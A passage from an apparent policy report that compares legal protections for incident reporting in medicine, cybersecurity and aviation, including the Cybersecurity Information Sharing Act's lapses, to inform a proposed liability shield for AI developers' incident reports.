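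McMichael and colleagues suggest that an apology may tell patients about an error they would not have discovered otherwise. A patient who can't quote the apology in court can still hire a lawyer and look for other evidence. Mistakes by physicians who don't operate may be less obvious, which could explain why the laws increased lawsuits against them. The study measured lawsuits and payments, not how often doctors apologised, so it can't show whether the laws increased disclosure. If they did, more injured patients learned the truth and got paid, which is bad for insurers but not necessarily for patients.

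Barring incident reports from evidence would have a similar weakness for AI developers. Their lawyers worry that a report will be used at trial, but they may worry more that someone will read it and discover a reason to sue.

### Liability protection for sharing cyber threats

Before Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies told it that legal uncertainty stopped them from warning one another about hackers. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the act's protections, which include an exemption from public-records requests, limits on liability for sharing information, and a rule that sharing it does not waive legal privileges. The act does not protect a company from lawsuits over a breach itself.

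The Department of Homeland Security built a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, so that companies and agencies could automatically exchange technical details of threats, such as the internet address an attack came from, within minutes. Use remained low. In June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing, while about 190 were receiving. Legal protection had not removed the incentive to receive warnings without sharing any.

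The department's inspector general found in September 2024 that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the volume of threat indicators shared had fallen by 93 percent. The inspectors attributed much of the drop in volume to one important contributor that had stopped using the service because of security concerns about transferring its data. They also criticised CISA, which runs the service, for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. An earlier inspection had found that the information was often of limited use, partly because so few participants contributed and CISA had too few staff. In 2025 the inspectors reported that volume had recovered but depended on a few contributors.

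These figures understate how much companies share. The act also protects companies that exchange information directly or through industry groups, which many may prefer to a government feed. Banks and utilities would hardly lobby for renewal if they thought the protection worthless. The inspectors' findings are better evidence that legal protection can't get companies to use an unhelpful service than that it has no effect on sharing.

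The legal protection has also become less dependable. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). It then lapsed again for a few days. The next extension, signed on 3 February, applied retroactively (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). That helped companies that had shared information during the gaps, but they could not have known at the time that it would. The current stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. A longer renewal has stalled partly because Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee responsible, insists on adding a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

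It is hard to tell from the lapse in autumn 2025 how much the protection affected sharing, because the lapse almost exactly coincided with a federal government shutdown that sent many CISA employees home. If companies shared less during those six weeks and more afterwards, either the lapse or the shutdown could have been the cause.

### Comparing the cases

Apology laws deal with private conversations and involve no reporting system to compare. The other cases differ in several ways that might explain their results.

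| Case | Who received reports | Feedback | Duty to report | Legal protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish aviation | Investigators bound to secrecy | Replies, briefings and published analysis | Yes, with fines | In statute, with penalties for leaks | Threefold rise in reported losses of separation |
| NASA's system | A research agency that can't punish anyone | Newsletter and safety alerts | No | Binding limit on FAA use | About a tenfold rise, then long growth |
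| Hospital safety organisations | Bodies chosen by the hospitals | Valued by members, weak nationally | Separate state duties | Broad, but courts disagree about its limits | 59 percent of hospitals joined, and harm barely changed |
| Michigan's hospitals | The injured patients | An explanation and sometimes an offer | Hospital policy | No new shield | Claims and lawsuits fell |
| Cyber threat sharing | A federal agency | Often of limited use | No | Broad, but temporary | Participation fell by more than half in two years |

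The two aviation systems did best at attracting reports. In both, reporters trusted the people who read their reports and could see what happened after they reported. NASA's system grew without a legal duty to report, so such a duty does not seem essential. Broad protection does not seem to be enough, since the cyber act offers it but attracted reports less successfully than the aviation systems. The 1976 change from the FAA to NASA is the most useful comparison for an AI law because it suggests that the same promise can fail or succeed depending on who uses the reports.

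The successful aviation systems mainly protected individuals from punishment rather than companies from lawsuits. The hospital act is the only one of the five that tried, on a large scale, to shield an institution's analysis from the people the institution had harmed, and the act's results are the hardest to interpret.

Even these conclusions are tentative. If trust, feedback, a duty and protection each count as present or absent, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. The fields also differ in ways the table leaves out. For example, pilots share the danger when they make a mistake, whereas an AI developer's staff usually do not.

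Some of the contrast between aviation and the other fields may also reflect the different aims of the people who supplied the evidence. Denmark's regulator and air traffic company supplied most of the Danish figures, and NASA publishes its own. The disappointing results in medicine and cybersecurity come largely from inspectors, whose job is to find faults.

A trial of an AI shield could avoid part of this problem by measuring the share of incidents that developers report, as the hospital inspectors did, instead of the number of reports. Auditors could examine a random sample of a developer's agent logs and check how many of the incidents in it the developer had reported. If they found 200 incidents and matching reports for 30, the share would be 15 percent. They could repeat the exercise a year after the shield took effect, using the same definition of an incident. A rise to 40 percent would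 not prove that the shield was responsible, but it could not result merely from the developer running more agents.
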